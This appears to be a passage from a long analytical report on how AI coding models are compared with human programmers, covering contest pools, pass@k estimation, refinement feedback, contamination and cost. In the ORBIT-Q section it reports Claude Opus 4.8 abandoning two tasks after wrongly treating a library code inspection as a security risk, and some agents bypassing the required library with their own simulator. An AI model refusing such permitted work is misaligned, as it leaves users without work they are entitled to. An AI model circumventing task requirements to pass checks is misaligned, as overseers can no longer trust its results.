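Hou and Ji also grouped the problems by the share of participants who eventually solved them. GPT-4 solved more than 90% of the problems that over 20% of participants had solved, and 33% of those that fewer than 10% had solved. Because the solve rate serves as a measure of difficulty, this breakdown shows where the model starts to fail, which makes it more informative than a single average.

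### "Faster than X% of submissions"

LeetCode's speed percentiles rank accepted programs only against each other, so they say nothing about how many problems a programmer can solve.

*A Performance Study of LLM-Generated Code on Leetcode* (Coignion, Quinton and Rouvoy, 2024) found that programs by CodeGen-6B-mono, a small open model, were faster on average than 73% of previous submissions. The model's pass@1 was only 4.5%, so the 73% describes the speed of the few programs that worked.

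Measuring speed only on accepted programs can be misleading, as results in *EvoCodeBench* show. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 11 of 100 problems in C++ and GPT-5.2 solved 90, but DeepSeek scored slightly higher on speed. On average, its accepted programs were faster than 73.11% of human submissions, compared with 71.87% for GPT-5.2. If each unsolved problem is counted as faster than 0% of human submissions, the averages become 8% for DeepSeek and 65% for GPT-5.2. *EvoCodeBench* acknowledges this effect and recommends reporting speed together with the number of problems solved.

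*GitHub Copilot* (2024), a study of the coding assistant, used the same kind of percentile and concluded that Copilot generates "more efficient code than the average human". But the study compared Copilot's accepted programs with other accepted programs. An average over accepted programs can also count one person several times if they keep submitting faster versions.

The ranking also changes as people add programs to it. Coignion and colleagues submitted Copilot's programs to LeetCode first, then programs from their other models, then the same Copilot programs again. Copilot's average rank fell from 77 to 54, which the researchers attribute to the thousands of programs they had added to LeetCode's records. LeetCode's timings were also noisy, and their average correlation with the researchers' own measurements of the same programs was only 0.28.

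Some researchers have compared models with earlier submissions on the assumption that people wrote most of them, but had no information about who those people were. *Performance Review on LLM for solving leetcode problems* (2025) makes the same assumption in reporting that programs by OpenAI's o1-mini were faster than 63% of previous submissions. The assumption becomes harder to defend as more people use models to write their code, because the submissions treated as human may include programs written by older models.

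*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Programming Platforms?* (2024) reports two kinds of comparison with human users. On 98 problems from LeetCode's archive, the models' accepted programs were faster than those of 63.10% of users on average. In LeetCode's live contests, the models outperformed an average of 53.7% of users. The first percentage compares the running times of programs that worked, while the second is a position in a contest, where a model loses points for every problem it fails to solve.

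## How much does the verdict depend on which people are in the pool?

QCoder's organisers designed their contests so that newcomers to quantum computing could take part, and the human average of 39.98% partly reflects who entered. The first contest, on 20 January 2024, had 255 participants, according to *量子プログラミングコンテストシステムの開発と量子回路シミュレータの WebAssembly 化*, a project summary from IPA, Japan's government agency for promoting information technology. Of these, 70% belonged to universities, 22% to companies or research institutes and 8% to secondary schools. The university group included students and staff from 40 institutions.

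These affiliations don't show how much anyone knew about quantum computing. A professor of quantum physics and a first-year economics student would both count as university participants. After the second contest, in August 2024, the organisers asked participants directly about their experience, and 45 of the 122 replied.

| Experience of quantum information | Replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Works or has worked in a related job | 1 | 2% |
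| Does or has done research | 11 | 24% |
| Has studied it, in a course or alone | 15 | 33% |
| Not very familiar with it | 15 | 33% |
| Not familiar with it | 3 | 7% |

Eighteen of the 45 participants said they had little or no familiarity with the field, but 12 said they had done research in it or held a related job. This is a more mixed group than 雪吉 and colleagues suggest when they conclude that many participants were close to beginners.

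The survey was also voluntary, and all 45 respondents wanted to enter the next contest. People who got stuck early and lost interest were probably less likely to reply. Newcomers made up between 15% and 78% of the contestants, depending on how many of the 77 people who didn't reply were newcomers.

The pool probably also changes from one contest to the next. About half of the August respondents had jobs, which surprised the organisers because programming contests mostly attract students. In January, only 22% of participants came from companies or research institutes. The categories don't match exactly, since a university lecturer would count only towards the August figure, but the August pool may have been older.

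By September 2024 the organisers had set 27 problems. The benchmark has 58, so at least 31 are newer than both contests. Mikuriya and colleagues don't report how experienced the people whose programs they averaged were. The human baseline therefore combines several groups of programmers in unknown proportions.

### How the mix changes the average

In an invented example, novices solve 15% of a benchmark's problems, students 45% and experts 90%. A model solves 65%. The human average is the sum of each group's success rate multiplied by its share of the pool.

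| | Success rate | Share of a beginner-heavy pool | Share of an expert-heavy pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 15% | 40% | 10% |
| Students | 45% | 45% | 40% |
| Experts | 90% | 15% | 50% |
| Average of the pool | – | 39.75% | 64.5% |

The model beats the average of the beginner-heavy pool by 25 percentage points, about the size of o3's lead on QCoder, but it leads the expert-heavy pool by only half a point, effectively a tie. Only the proportions of novices, students and experts differ between the two comparisons. The model's score and the scores at each skill level are the same.

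The model is 20 points ahead of the students and 25 points behind the experts, whatever the mix of people in the pool. These two figures are also more informative than the comparison with the average. The model ties with the average of the expert-heavy pool, but each of the three groups is at least 20 points above or below the model, so the tie doesn't mean that many people in the pool are about as good as the model.

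QCoder's published human average of 39.98% doesn't show whether o3, at 65.52%, did better than contestants with research or work experience in the field. Suppose those contestants wrote 27% of the programs, which was their share of the survey replies. If 90% of their programs succeeded, only about 22% of everyone else's did, and o3 was far behind the experienced group. If only 50% of their programs succeeded, about 36% of everyone else's did, and o3 was ahead of both groups.

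The dataset contains no personal information, so other researchers probably can't separate the contestants by background. They could still separate strong contestants from weak ones if the data show which programs came from the same person.

### Pools of experts

Other benchmarks use people chosen for their skill. BigCodeBench, from June 2024, has 1,140 Python tasks that require calls to several software libraries, as ordinary programming work often does. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025), 20 human experts worked with GPT-4 to build and refine the tasks, seven experts cross-checked them, and average human performance was 97%. The best models of the time scored about 60% on one version of the benchmark and 50% on another, according to *An evaluation of LLM code generation capabilities through graded exercises* (2024).

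In the same year, Hou and Ji found that GPT-4 ranked above the 85th percentile of participants in most of the practice-site contests they studied. A reader would conclude from this that models were better than most programmers, but from the BigCodeBench result that they were much worse. Anyone could enter the contests, whereas the 97% human score on BigCodeBench came from experts. This difference in pools can't explain the whole contrast, because the two studies also used different tasks.

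A human average close to 100% also helps check the benchmark. If experts can solve nearly every task, the instructions and tests are probably sound, and a model's failures mostly come from the model rather than the benchmark. But such a baseline shows little about how people vary. An average of 97% doesn't show whether an ordinary working programmer would have scored 90% or 50% on the same tasks.

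The evaluation organisation METR also tests skilled people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) compares them with publicly available models on tasks relevant to AI research. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people. This is stronger evidence of ability than beating the average in an open contest, because the pool contains few beginners to lower the human score.

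The result was different on tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A comparison with a skilled pool can therefore give different verdicts for different tasks, even within AI research.

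METR's human testers affect the results in a second way, because METR measures a task's difficulty by how long they take to finish it. Suppose specialists need two hours for a task and capable programmers from another field need six. A model that can barely complete the task will look able to do two hours of human work if the testers were specialists, and six hours if they were not. A less experienced pool makes the model look better here too, even though METR never calculates a human success rate.

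### Quantum programming against two specialists

*ORBIT-Q* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) is a quantum programming benchmark with a human baseline at the opposite end of the range from QCoder's. Its 12 tasks come from realistic research work, and one requires a program that optimises a 512-qubit circuit. The competitors were coding agents, which are language models with software that lets them run commands, inspect files and revise their code. Each task had an expert reference program written with the quantum library TensorCircuit-NG.

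Each agent had 30 minutes per task. A solution had to give the right numbers and do its quantum calculations with the required library. Some agents got the numbers right by writing their own simulator instead. To catch this, Zhang and Chen had GPT-5.5 inspect the source code, and people reviewed the unclear cases.

| Model and agent, using TensorCircuit-NG | Tasks solved, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 10 |
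| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | 6 |

Zhang and Chen conclude that agents still fall well short of human experts. But the experts' own programs define a full score, so the experts pass every task by definition, and an agent can at best tie with them on the number of tasks solved. Some of the agents' failures also had little to do with programming skill. Claude Opus 4.8 failed three tasks, and in two of them it stopped because it mistook an inspection of the library's code for a cybersecurity risk.

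The comparison of running times is more informative because an agent's program could be faster than the expert's, although no agent's programs were faster on average. On the tasks that GPT-5.5 solved, its programs took about 2.2 times as long as the reference programs. Zhang and Chen also gave it a checklist of ways to make TensorCircuit-NG code faster. It then used about 40% fewer tokens, but it still solved ten tasks, and its programs still took about 2.2 times as long. So the experts' advantage came from more than tips that could be put in a checklist.

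Zhang and Chen disclose that they also wrote TensorCircuit-NG, and few people can know the library better. Their baseline is close to the best anyone could do with this software. A physicist who had used TensorCircuit-NG for a month might well write slower programs than GPT-5.5, or solve fewer than ten of the tasks in half an hour.

In 2025, o3 beat the human baseline on QCoder, but in 2026 the newer GPT-5.5 fell short of the human baseline in *ORBIT-Q*. Both results can be right because the baselines come from different people. The QCoder baseline is an average over contestants, 40% of whom had little or no familiarity with the field in the August 2024 survey. The *ORBIT-Q* baseline is the finished work of specialists. Similarly, the model in the invented example, which solves 65% of problems, would beat the average of the beginner-heavy pool and lose to the experts.

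The benchmarks differ in more than their pools. QCoder's problems are short exercises in building circuits, while those in *ORBIT-Q* are complete research calculations. QCoder also gives no credit for fast programs. Zhang and Chen left out Qiskit, the library QCoder uses, because it lacks features that their tasks need. Researchers would have to give contest entrants and specialists the same problems to find out how much of the contrast comes from the people alone.

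### When a system beats everyone in the pool

A system that scores higher than every person in a pool also scores higher than any weighted average of their scores. The algorithm division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026 had 12 human finalists, all among the best in the world. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved all five problems and earned 8,300 points, while the best human earned 4,300. None of the finalists solved problems C or E.

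The contest was an exhibition match at an event that OpenAI sponsored, and the system used extra computing power on each problem. These conditions affect how fair the contest was, but replacing some of the finalists with other strong programmers would probably not have changed who won, because the runner-up had only about half the system's points. By contrast, an average such as QCoder's can rise or fall by tens of points with the mix of entrants.

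Sakana AI, a Japanese company, had earlier reported that its agent came first in an AtCoder contest with 804 human participants, using $1,300 of computing. That contest belonged to a different series, in which contestants look for the best answer they can find to an open-ended problem. First place among 804 people can be easier to win than first place among the 12 people at the finals if the best programmers don't enter the larger contest.

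The IOI's pool of contestants stays fairly similar from year to year because countries select their best secondary-school programmers to compete. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's system was at the 49th percentile of contestants in 2024 and the 98th in 2025, when only five of the 330 human participants did better. In 2026 Ginsburg's system outscored every human contestant. The contestants cannot have changed enough to explain a jump from the middle of the ranking to the top within a year or two, so it must come mainly from better AI systems.

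Even the 49th percentile was a strong result in 2024, because the average IOI contestant is one of the best young programmers in their country and would probably do very well in an open online contest. They are far more capable than the average entrant in a contest designed to welcome newcomers.

A model that beats the best people in one field may not beat the best in another. Zhang and Chen's paper came out in the same month as the AtCoder finals. The finalists specialise in algorithm puzzles with exact answers, and a quantum physicist who wrote TensorCircuit-NG might do badly at those. The model in OpenAI's contest system was comparable to GPT-5.6, which is one version newer than the model that fell short of the expert programs in *ORBIT-Q*.

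### One exam score and three percentiles

A case from law shows how much the pool can matter even when the test and the score stay the same. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez found that this estimate relied on February sittings in Illinois. Many February candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July, and these repeat takers tend to score lower than other candidates.

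Martínez estimated that the same score was at about the 62nd percentile among first-time takers and about the 48th among those who passed, so GPT-4 was slightly below the middle of the group that goes on to practise law. On the essay section alone, it was at about the 42nd percentile of first-time takers and the 15th percentile of those who passed.

These percentiles are all arithmetically correct. But most people who read that GPT-4 was in the top 10% probably compared it with lawyers, and the February candidates included many people who had failed to qualify as lawyers. Readers make a similar mistake if they assume QCoder's average represents professional quantum programmers.

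### People who use AI during the contest

So far the human side has consisted of people working unaided, but this is no longer a safe assumption. ISUCON is a Japanese contest in which teams have eight hours to make a slow web service run as fast as possible. For the 2026 contest, 856 teams with 1,596 members registered, and the organisers placed no limit on the use of AI.

In *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評*, whywaita (2026), one of the people who set the problem, explains this decision by saying that a complete ban would have been impossible to enforce. The organisers also felt that anything should be allowed in ISUCON and that the fastest team should win. They had discussed a ban or restrictions early on, partly because they worried that the contest would come down to how much each team spent on coding agents.

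Many people who had practised on problems from earlier years reported that agents could quickly beat the winning scores from those years, so the organisers changed the new problem. Earlier contests had almost always included a mistake called N+1, in which a program requests a list from a database and then sends a separate request for each item on it. The organisers left it out this time, partly because agents fix it almost instantly. They also put important clues outside the source code, for example in server logs and in delays between servers on different continents, so that teams could not simply hand the code to an agent.

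The 2026 contest, like the previous one in December 2024, did not limit the use of AI. But the coding agents that many programmers now use only came out in 2025, so a team with the same members and skills would probably have worked completely differently in the two contests. Researchers who compared a model with ISUCON teams from both years would need separate baselines for people who mostly wrote their own code and people who mostly directed agents.

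雪吉 and colleagues wrote in 2024 that if contestants use AI, real competition disappears at skill levels below the AI's, because everyone weaker than the model can submit its programs instead of their own. Suppose that in the beginner-heavy pool from the invented example, all the novices and students submit programs by the model that solves 65% of the problems, while the experts continue to work alone. The pool's average rises from 39.75% to 68.75%, so the model now scores below the average, even though 85% of the people in the pool are using it.

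If only half of the novices and half of the students use the model, the average is 54.25%. The model still leads, but by about 11 points instead of 25. Researchers who didn't know how many people had used it might think that programmers had improved or that the problems had become easier.

AI use probably had only a small effect on the first two QCoder contests. According to 雪吉 and colleagues, AI systems did not yet outperform most people in programming contests in 2024. GPT-4o-mini, a model from that year, solved only 19% of the benchmark's problems. The effect may be larger for the 31 or more later problems, since reasoning models such as o3 became available in 2025. A contestant who used o3 on one of these problems would have raised the human average that Mikuriya and colleagues compared o3 with.

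If the people in a pool were allowed to use AI, the record should include which model they had, because their results also depend on it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. All participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new data).

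People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. Participants were randomly assigned a model, so the gap is unlikely to come from one group being more skilled, but a pilot on a single task can't show whether the ratio would hold on other tasks. If the speed-up is typical, a baseline from people who use AI goes out of date with each new model, even if researchers retest the same people.

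A baseline of programmers with AI assistants can still be useful. For example, an employer whose programmers already have an assistant may want to know whether a model working alone can match them. Jaffe and Sherburn's experts had the same AI assistant as the models they competed against, so that comparison was mainly about who had the better ideas for experiments. A baseline becomes misleading when researchers present people who used AI as people who didn't, or don't know whether they used it.

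### When the average entrant is the right comparison

An average over a mixed pool is the right figure for some questions. The organisers of an online contest, for example, may want to know whether AI would spoil the competition, so they need to compare models with the people who actually enter. TensorCircuit-NG's developers are irrelevant to that comparison unless they plan to take part. If the QCoder average describes typical submissions, o3's lead suggests that many contestants could have improved their results by giving the problems to o3, whether or not a specialist would have beaten it.

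The same applies to a company whose programmers are new to quantum computing. Without a model, one of them would have to learn Qiskit from the documentation, and a beginner-friendly contest gives reasonable evidence of how that would go. An expert baseline could mislead the company in the other direction, because a program that takes twice as long as a specialist's may be adequate if there is no specialist to hire.

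Large pools also give a more stable baseline. An average over hundreds of entrants hardly changes if one of them is missing, while a baseline from two experts depends heavily on what those two know. Experts in a field as small as quantum programming may also have helped write the benchmark or the software it uses, as Zhang and Chen did, and few outsiders can check how representative they are.

For these uses, readers need to know who was in the pool, and the conclusion should be limited to those people. Mikuriya and colleagues are fairly careful about this in places. They write that o3 generally outperforms human coders "in our datasets", and their conclusion refers to code that people submitted to programming contests. People can easily drop these qualifications when they repeat the result as a claim about human programmers. Of the 45 people who answered the QCoder survey, only one had ever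 held a job related to quantum information, so the average is very weak evidence about professionals in the field.

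## Did people and models get the same attempts, feedback and information?

A contestant who fails a QCoder problem can submit another program, while o3's 65.52% comes from a single attempt at each problem. Researchers can give a model more chances through independent attempts, where it starts afresh each time and sees only the problem, or through refinement, where it uses feedback to revise its failed program. Independent attempts help when a model fails by chance. Refinement can also help when a model makes the same mistake every time, because the feedback may reveal it.

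People in contests mostly work by refining their solutions, so the closest comparison would give a model the same number of submissions and the same feedback. Even then, people and models may differ in how fast they work, the resources each attempt uses and how much they already know about the problem.

### Independent attempts

Chen and colleagues generated up to 200 independent programs per problem and reported pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They regarded repeated sampling as an approximation of how programmers work, since people also try several approaches and fix bugs. The approximation is rough because independent attempts involve no feedback.

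If a model solves a problem in one attempt with probability p, it fails all of k independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this last probability over all its problems.

Two models with the same single-attempt rate can have very different results after five attempts, as in this invented example.

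| | Chance of success per attempt | One attempt | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% on every problem | 40% | 92% |
| Model B | 80% on half the problems, 0% on the rest | 40% | 50% |

Model A has a 40% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, so with five attempts it solves about 92% of problems (1 − 0.6^5). Model B has an 80% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest, so it also averages 40% on one attempt, but five attempts raise that only to about 50%. If 70% of people eventually solve each problem, Model A beats them with five attempts and Model B does not. A reader who knows only the single-attempt score can't tell the two models apart.

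The best models in 2026 are closer to Model B on some quantum benchmarks. Seefried and colleagues found that on the benchmarks that run real tests, the strongest models gained at most about six percentage points from five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.8% on the hard version of Qiskit HumanEval, and if that had been its chance of success on every task, five attempts would have raised its score to more than 99%. Smaller models specially trained for quantum programming gained up to 38 points from five attempts, and the order of the models in the lower half of the ranking changed.

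Estimating pass@k takes some care. Suppose a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them pass. If a researcher picks k of the n attempts at random, the chance of picking only failures is the number of ways to choose k failures divided by the number of ways to choose any k attempts. Chen and colleagues' estimate is therefore

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For example, if two out of five attempts pass, there are ten ways to choose two attempts, and three of them contain only failures. The estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70%.

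Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed pass rate into the simpler formula gives a biased estimate. Here, a pass rate of 40% would give 1 − 0.6², or 64%. The bias is easiest to see when a researcher makes only one attempt at each problem. The observed pass rate for each problem is then either 0% or 100%, and the simpler formula returns that same value for any k. Model A's average would therefore be 40% even for five attempts, when the right answer is 92%. With more attempts per problem the error shrinks, but the estimate is still too low on average.

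A model's best settings, such as its temperature (how random its output is), also depend on k. For one of the smaller versions of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with a hundred, because varied attempts are more likely to include a success. A model's pass@1 and pass@100 may therefore come from different settings.

A high pass@k is only useful if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. A version of Codex with further training solved 77.5% of problems when any of a hundred attempts could count, but only 44.5% when the researchers had to pick one without running the tests, by taking the program to which the model gave the highest average probability. In a contest, the judge identifies the successful program for people too. So it is reasonable to compare pass@k with the share of people who succeed within k submissions, as long as readers remember that people had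 feedback between submissions.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, but they were not in Seefried and colleagues' test on QCoder problems. Claude Fable 5.1's 43.0% in that test isn't a first-attempt rate, because it includes four attempts per problem that the model wrote after seeing its earlier programs. Its higher rate within five attempts, 67.2%, may be partly due to the unreliable grading, since every extra attempt is another chance for the grading model to pass a wrong program.

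### Refinement on QCoder

Mikuriya and colleagues tested refinement with up to 15 rounds, counting the first attempt as round 1. After each failure, the model received the problem again, its own program and a short message. The messages differed in how much they revealed:

- After a crash, the model saw the text of the Python error.
- If the circuit was too deep, the message said so and asked for a more efficient one.
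- If the program used a forbidden gate or module, the message did not say which one.
- If the final state was wrong, the model learned only that the answer was wrong.

All the models on the chart made most of their gain at round 2. The feedback messages may explain this. A model can often repair a crash or replace a forbidden gate after one message, so the programs that still fail are more likely to be those that produce a wrong state, where the feedback is least helpful.

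According to the abstract, o3 reached "up to 78%", which corresponds to 45 of the 58 problems, seven more than it solved in one attempt. Eight of its first programs probably failed because they used forbidden gates, so repairing seven of them would account for the whole gain. This is only a plausible explanation, because the paper does not list the additional problems o3 solved.

The human success rate also rose steadily over the rounds. Mikuriya and colleagues plot it as a line below o3's, but the only number they give for it in the text is 39.98%, which is 38 percentage points below o3's 78%. If the 39.98% is a rate without refinement, the abstract compares o3 with feedback to people without it. If people had reached, for example, 55% by the round in which o3 reached 78%, o3's lead would be 23 points, about the same as in the single-attempt comparison.

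If the 39.98% is instead an average over final versions, the human line would start lower and climb towards it, and the abstract's comparison would be much fairer. Either way, o3 was ahead of the human average, and comparing o3's peak with the human line at the same round would give the size of the lead.

### A dip in o3's curve

The success rate of o3 fell slightly between rounds 3 and 4, then rose sharply between rounds 4 and 5. Mikuriya and colleagues attribute these fluctuations to non-determinism, which means that the same model can give different outputs for the same input and settings.

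Non-determinism alone can't reduce a count of the problems solved so far. According to the paper, the model stops working on a problem once a program passes. If o3 had solved 42 of the 58 problems by the end of round 3, it would revise only its programs for the other 16 in round 4. Even if all 16 failed again, the count would stay at 42. The curve must therefore show something other than this count.

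The researchers may have done a separate run for each number of rounds. The four-round run would then have started with new first attempts, and it could have been less lucky than the three-round run. This fits their explanation and the chart's caption, which describes how the success rate changes "when we change the number of refinement iterations". If so, the 78% is the best of up to 15 runs, and some of it is probably luck. The sharp rise at round 5 may also be partly luck.

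The other possibility is that the models kept revising programs after they had passed, and that the curve shows how many of the latest versions were correct. This contradicts the paper's description, but revision can make a program worse. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, a set of programs for nine contest problems. The programs had an average score of 69.5 out of 100. After eight revisions without feedback, the latest versions averaged 52.4, while the best version of each program along the way averaged 93.6. If QCoder's curve was made this way, it understates how many problems o3 had solved at some point.

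The human line is smoother, probably because it averages over about 1,740 programs, so good and bad luck largely cancel out.

### The gold line at the olympiad

The number of attempts can decide whether a model gets a gold medal. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues tested Nemotron-3-Nano-CC, a fairly small Nvidia model that they trained further on contest problems. On the six problems of IOI 2025, it scored 291 out of 600 points with one program per problem and 468 with a refinement method called GenCorrect. The gold medal threshold was 438.3.

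In each of GenCorrect's five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and the system submits ten that differ as much as possible from one another. The judge returns a score for each subtask (a part of the problem with its own limits on the input). The system gives the model these scores and three of its earlier programs before the next round. It keeps the best score on each subtask, so GenCorrect's total, unlike o3's curve, can't fall from one round to the next.

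Five rounds of ten give the model 50 submissions per problem, the same limit as contestants have. In number of submissions, 468 is therefore a fairer figure to compare with the gold threshold than 291, the model's result with one submission. However, the model could write up to 1,000 programs per problem and choose the 50 from those, which no contestant has time to do.

More independent attempts would have helped almost as much as refinement. The model reached 461 points with 200 independent programs per problem, counting the best score on each subtask, but scoring all 200 would have required four times the permitted number of submissions. GenCorrect's main advantage was that it reached about the same score with a quarter of the submissions.

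The number of rounds also changed which of two models scored higher. After one round, Nemotron-3-Nano-CC had 360.6 points and the much larger Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC had 343.9. After five rounds, the larger model led by 502.0 to 468.2. If the gold threshold had been 350 points, only the smaller model would have reached it after one round.

A version of the larger model outscored every contestant at IOI 2026, with 535.4 points. The best contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Like the contestants, the model had two five-hour sessions and could submit at most one program a minute. The organisers did not supervise its run or include it in the official ranking.

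The system used up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at once. For the last round, the researchers raised the number of programs per problem from 200 to 1,000, bringing the maximum total to 1,800. Even with this many chips, they chose a faster but less accurate version of the model, judging that more attempts within five hours would be worth more than better ones. Storing the model's numbers at lower precision cut its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% of the available points, but the model then produced text 3.7 times as fast.

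Ficek and colleagues say they compared systems under the same time and submission limits, but not with equal resources. This seems right. The result is strong evidence that a large, well-funded system can beat the best young programmers in five hours, but it doesn't show that one copy of the model on one machine would.

### What the feedback contains

Two competitors with the same number of submissions may still learn different amounts from each submission. Deng and colleagues tested this on the IOI 2026 problems with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They compared the judge's feedback with reports from Arbiter, a second model they had trained to find mistakes in programs. Arbiter reads the problem and the program, runs its own tests and describes possible mistakes. It has no access to the judge's hidden tests.

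GPT-OSS-120B had an expected score of 334.6 points with the judge's feedback and 385.46 with Arbiter's reports. Only the score with Arbiter's reports was above the gold threshold of 361.12. Both versions kept to the same limit of 50 submissions per problem. Arbiter's reviews didn't count as submissions, but they took extra computing power.

The same researchers compared three kinds of feedback on 12 of the hardest problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. GPT-OSS-120B began with programs that averaged 12.8 points out of 100. The figures below are its average best scores with up to eight more submissions.

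| What the model saw before each revision | Average best score |
|---|---|
| Only its previous program | 28.5 |
| The judge's verdict and score | 35.5 |
| Arbiter's verdict and explanation | 39.1 |

More than half of the improvement came without any feedback, so a higher score after several rounds may be due to the extra attempts rather than the judge's messages.

Ficek and colleagues found a similar effect when comparing two contests. At the ICPC World Finals, a contest for university teams, the judge only accepts or rejects each program. On the 2025 problems, Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC went from solving 9.0 of the 12 problems to solving 9.6 after two rounds, then stopped improving. At the IOI, where it also received a score for each subtask, it passed the gold threshold only after three rounds and finished far above it.

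People can also get better feedback by writing their own tests. Qiskit is free, so a QCoder contestant could install it and inspect a circuit's final state before submitting. This would show which amplitudes were wrong and by how much. In Mikuriya and colleagues' refinement test, a model that produced a wrong state was told only that the state was wrong. This put the models at a disadvantage in correcting wrong states, which were the hardest mistakes for them to fix.

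### What each side knew beforehand

QCoder contestants had usually solved the earlier parts of a series before they reached a later one. An article introducing QCoder describes an example from the second contest, in which problems A3 and A5 require much the same state. A simple chain of gates passes A3, but A5 accepts only the solution that doubles the number of linked qubits at each step. A contestant who had solved A3 already had a circuit that produced the right state and only had to make it shallower for A5. The models' prompts contained a description of the problem, its constraints and a code template, but nothing from earlier parts of the series. This gave people an advantage on later problems that isn't visible in the 39.98% figure.

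The prompts also told the models to write only the body of one function, with no additional imports. This instruction may have caused some of the crashes from missing imports, such as that of Python's math module. The sample program in the QCoder article imports the math module outside the function, so human contestants do not seem to have had the same restriction.

Models may have had a much larger advantage from their training data. Contestants first see a problem when the contest begins, but the training data of a model trained afterwards may include the problem and its solution, which is called contamination. QCoder publishes solutions after each contest, and the article prints a complete program of about a dozen lines for a problem almost identical to A5. A model that has memorised this program needs neither the insight nor the attempts that A5 required of people.

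It is hard to tell how much contamination helped o3, because a model cannot necessarily reproduce a page it saw once in training. But the effect can be large. GPT-4's success rate on LeetCode was more than 40 percentage points lower on problems published after its training data ended, although those problems may also have been somewhat harder. Mikuriya and colleagues could make the same check by comparing o3's results on QCoder problems from before and after its training data ended, but they do not report one.

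The safest way to avoid contamination is to use unpublished problems. In the IOI 2026 run, the model attempted the problems before they became public. The IOI 2025 results are less secure. Ficek and colleagues removed those problems from the data for their own additional training, but the original models may already have learned from them. Seefried and colleagues wrote 96 new quantum tasks partly to avoid contamination. New tasks stay uncontaminated only until they, or discussions of them, enter training data.

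### Attempts, time or cost

A model's round of refinement and a person's resubmission look alike in a log but may involve very different amounts of work. A person may spend twenty minutes testing ideas between submissions, or five seconds fixing a typo. A reasoning model may draft and reject several solutions before it produces the program that counts as its first attempt.

It is unclear whether people and o3 got the same amount of feedback in the QCoder data. Mikuriya and colleagues say the 20 or so earlier versions of each human program came from editing, but call them submissions in a table. If people submitted every version, they received a verdict from the judge on each one, and the 20 versions are roughly comparable to 20 of o3's rounds. If the versions are saved edits, people may have received verdicts on only a few of them, so o3 may have had more feedback by round 5 than a person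 had by version 5.

Researchers can match people and models on attempts, time or cost. In an invented example, a programmer takes two hours and costs $120 per problem, and solves 75% of the problems within five submissions. A model takes one minute and costs 50 cents per round of refinement.

| Both sides get | Rounds for the model | Programmer | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five submissions per problem | 5 | 75% | 60% |
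| Two hours per problem | 120 | 75% | 72% |
| $120 per problem | 240 | 75% | 78% |

The programmer wins clearly on attempts and narrowly on time, and the model wins on cost.

Two reasons to give people and models the same number of submissions are that the judge's verdicts are scarce in a contest and that archives record submissions more reliably than working time. But a limit on submissions doesn't limit the work behind them. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a score of 439.28 at IOI 2025 with up to 2,000 model generations, one point above the gold threshold, and 507.66 with up to 5,000. Penalties for failed submissions also matter. On the ICPC 2025 problems, the same system needed up to 100 submissions for some of the problems it solved. In the contest, each rejected submission for a problem that a team later solves adds 20 minutes to its time, so a team that solved a problem on its hundredth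 submission would have 33 hours added.

Giving people and models the same amount of time suits anyone with a deadline, and it is how contests treat people, but the result can depend on how much time they get. *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI systems can reproduce published machine learning research, recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in the field. It compared three human attempts at each of four papers with a 36-hour run of OpenAI's o1. The model made most of its progress in the first hour, while people started slowly, perhaps because they were reading the paper. The model was still ahead at three hours, but people were ahead after 24 hours.

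The PaperBench participants chose the papers they felt most confident about, so other people might have needed longer to overtake o1. Newer models can make progress for much longer than o1, so the exact time at which people overtook it is mainly of historical interest. Comparing people and models by elapsed time is a more lasting problem, because a system that writes thousands of programs can finish sooner by spreading them over hundreds of chips, whereas a person can't do five hours of work in one.

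Matching on cost takes the hardware into account and is probably most useful to an employer, who has to pay for the programmer or the model. *EvoCodeBench* points out that benchmarks rarely report the time and memory that refinement uses, so readers can't distinguish a system that solves problems quickly from one that needs a lot of time and memory for trial and error. But costs are hard to compare because contestants work for nothing, the price of running a model can fall within months, and researchers have to decide whether to include the cost of training the model or educating the programmer.

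A contest organiser would naturally compare people and models with equal submissions and equal time, since entrants face those rules. An employer would care more about cost and might accept a hundred failed attempts if they were cheap and a reliable test could identify the one that worked. Without such a test, someone has to check the programs by hand, and the cost of using the model should include that person's time.

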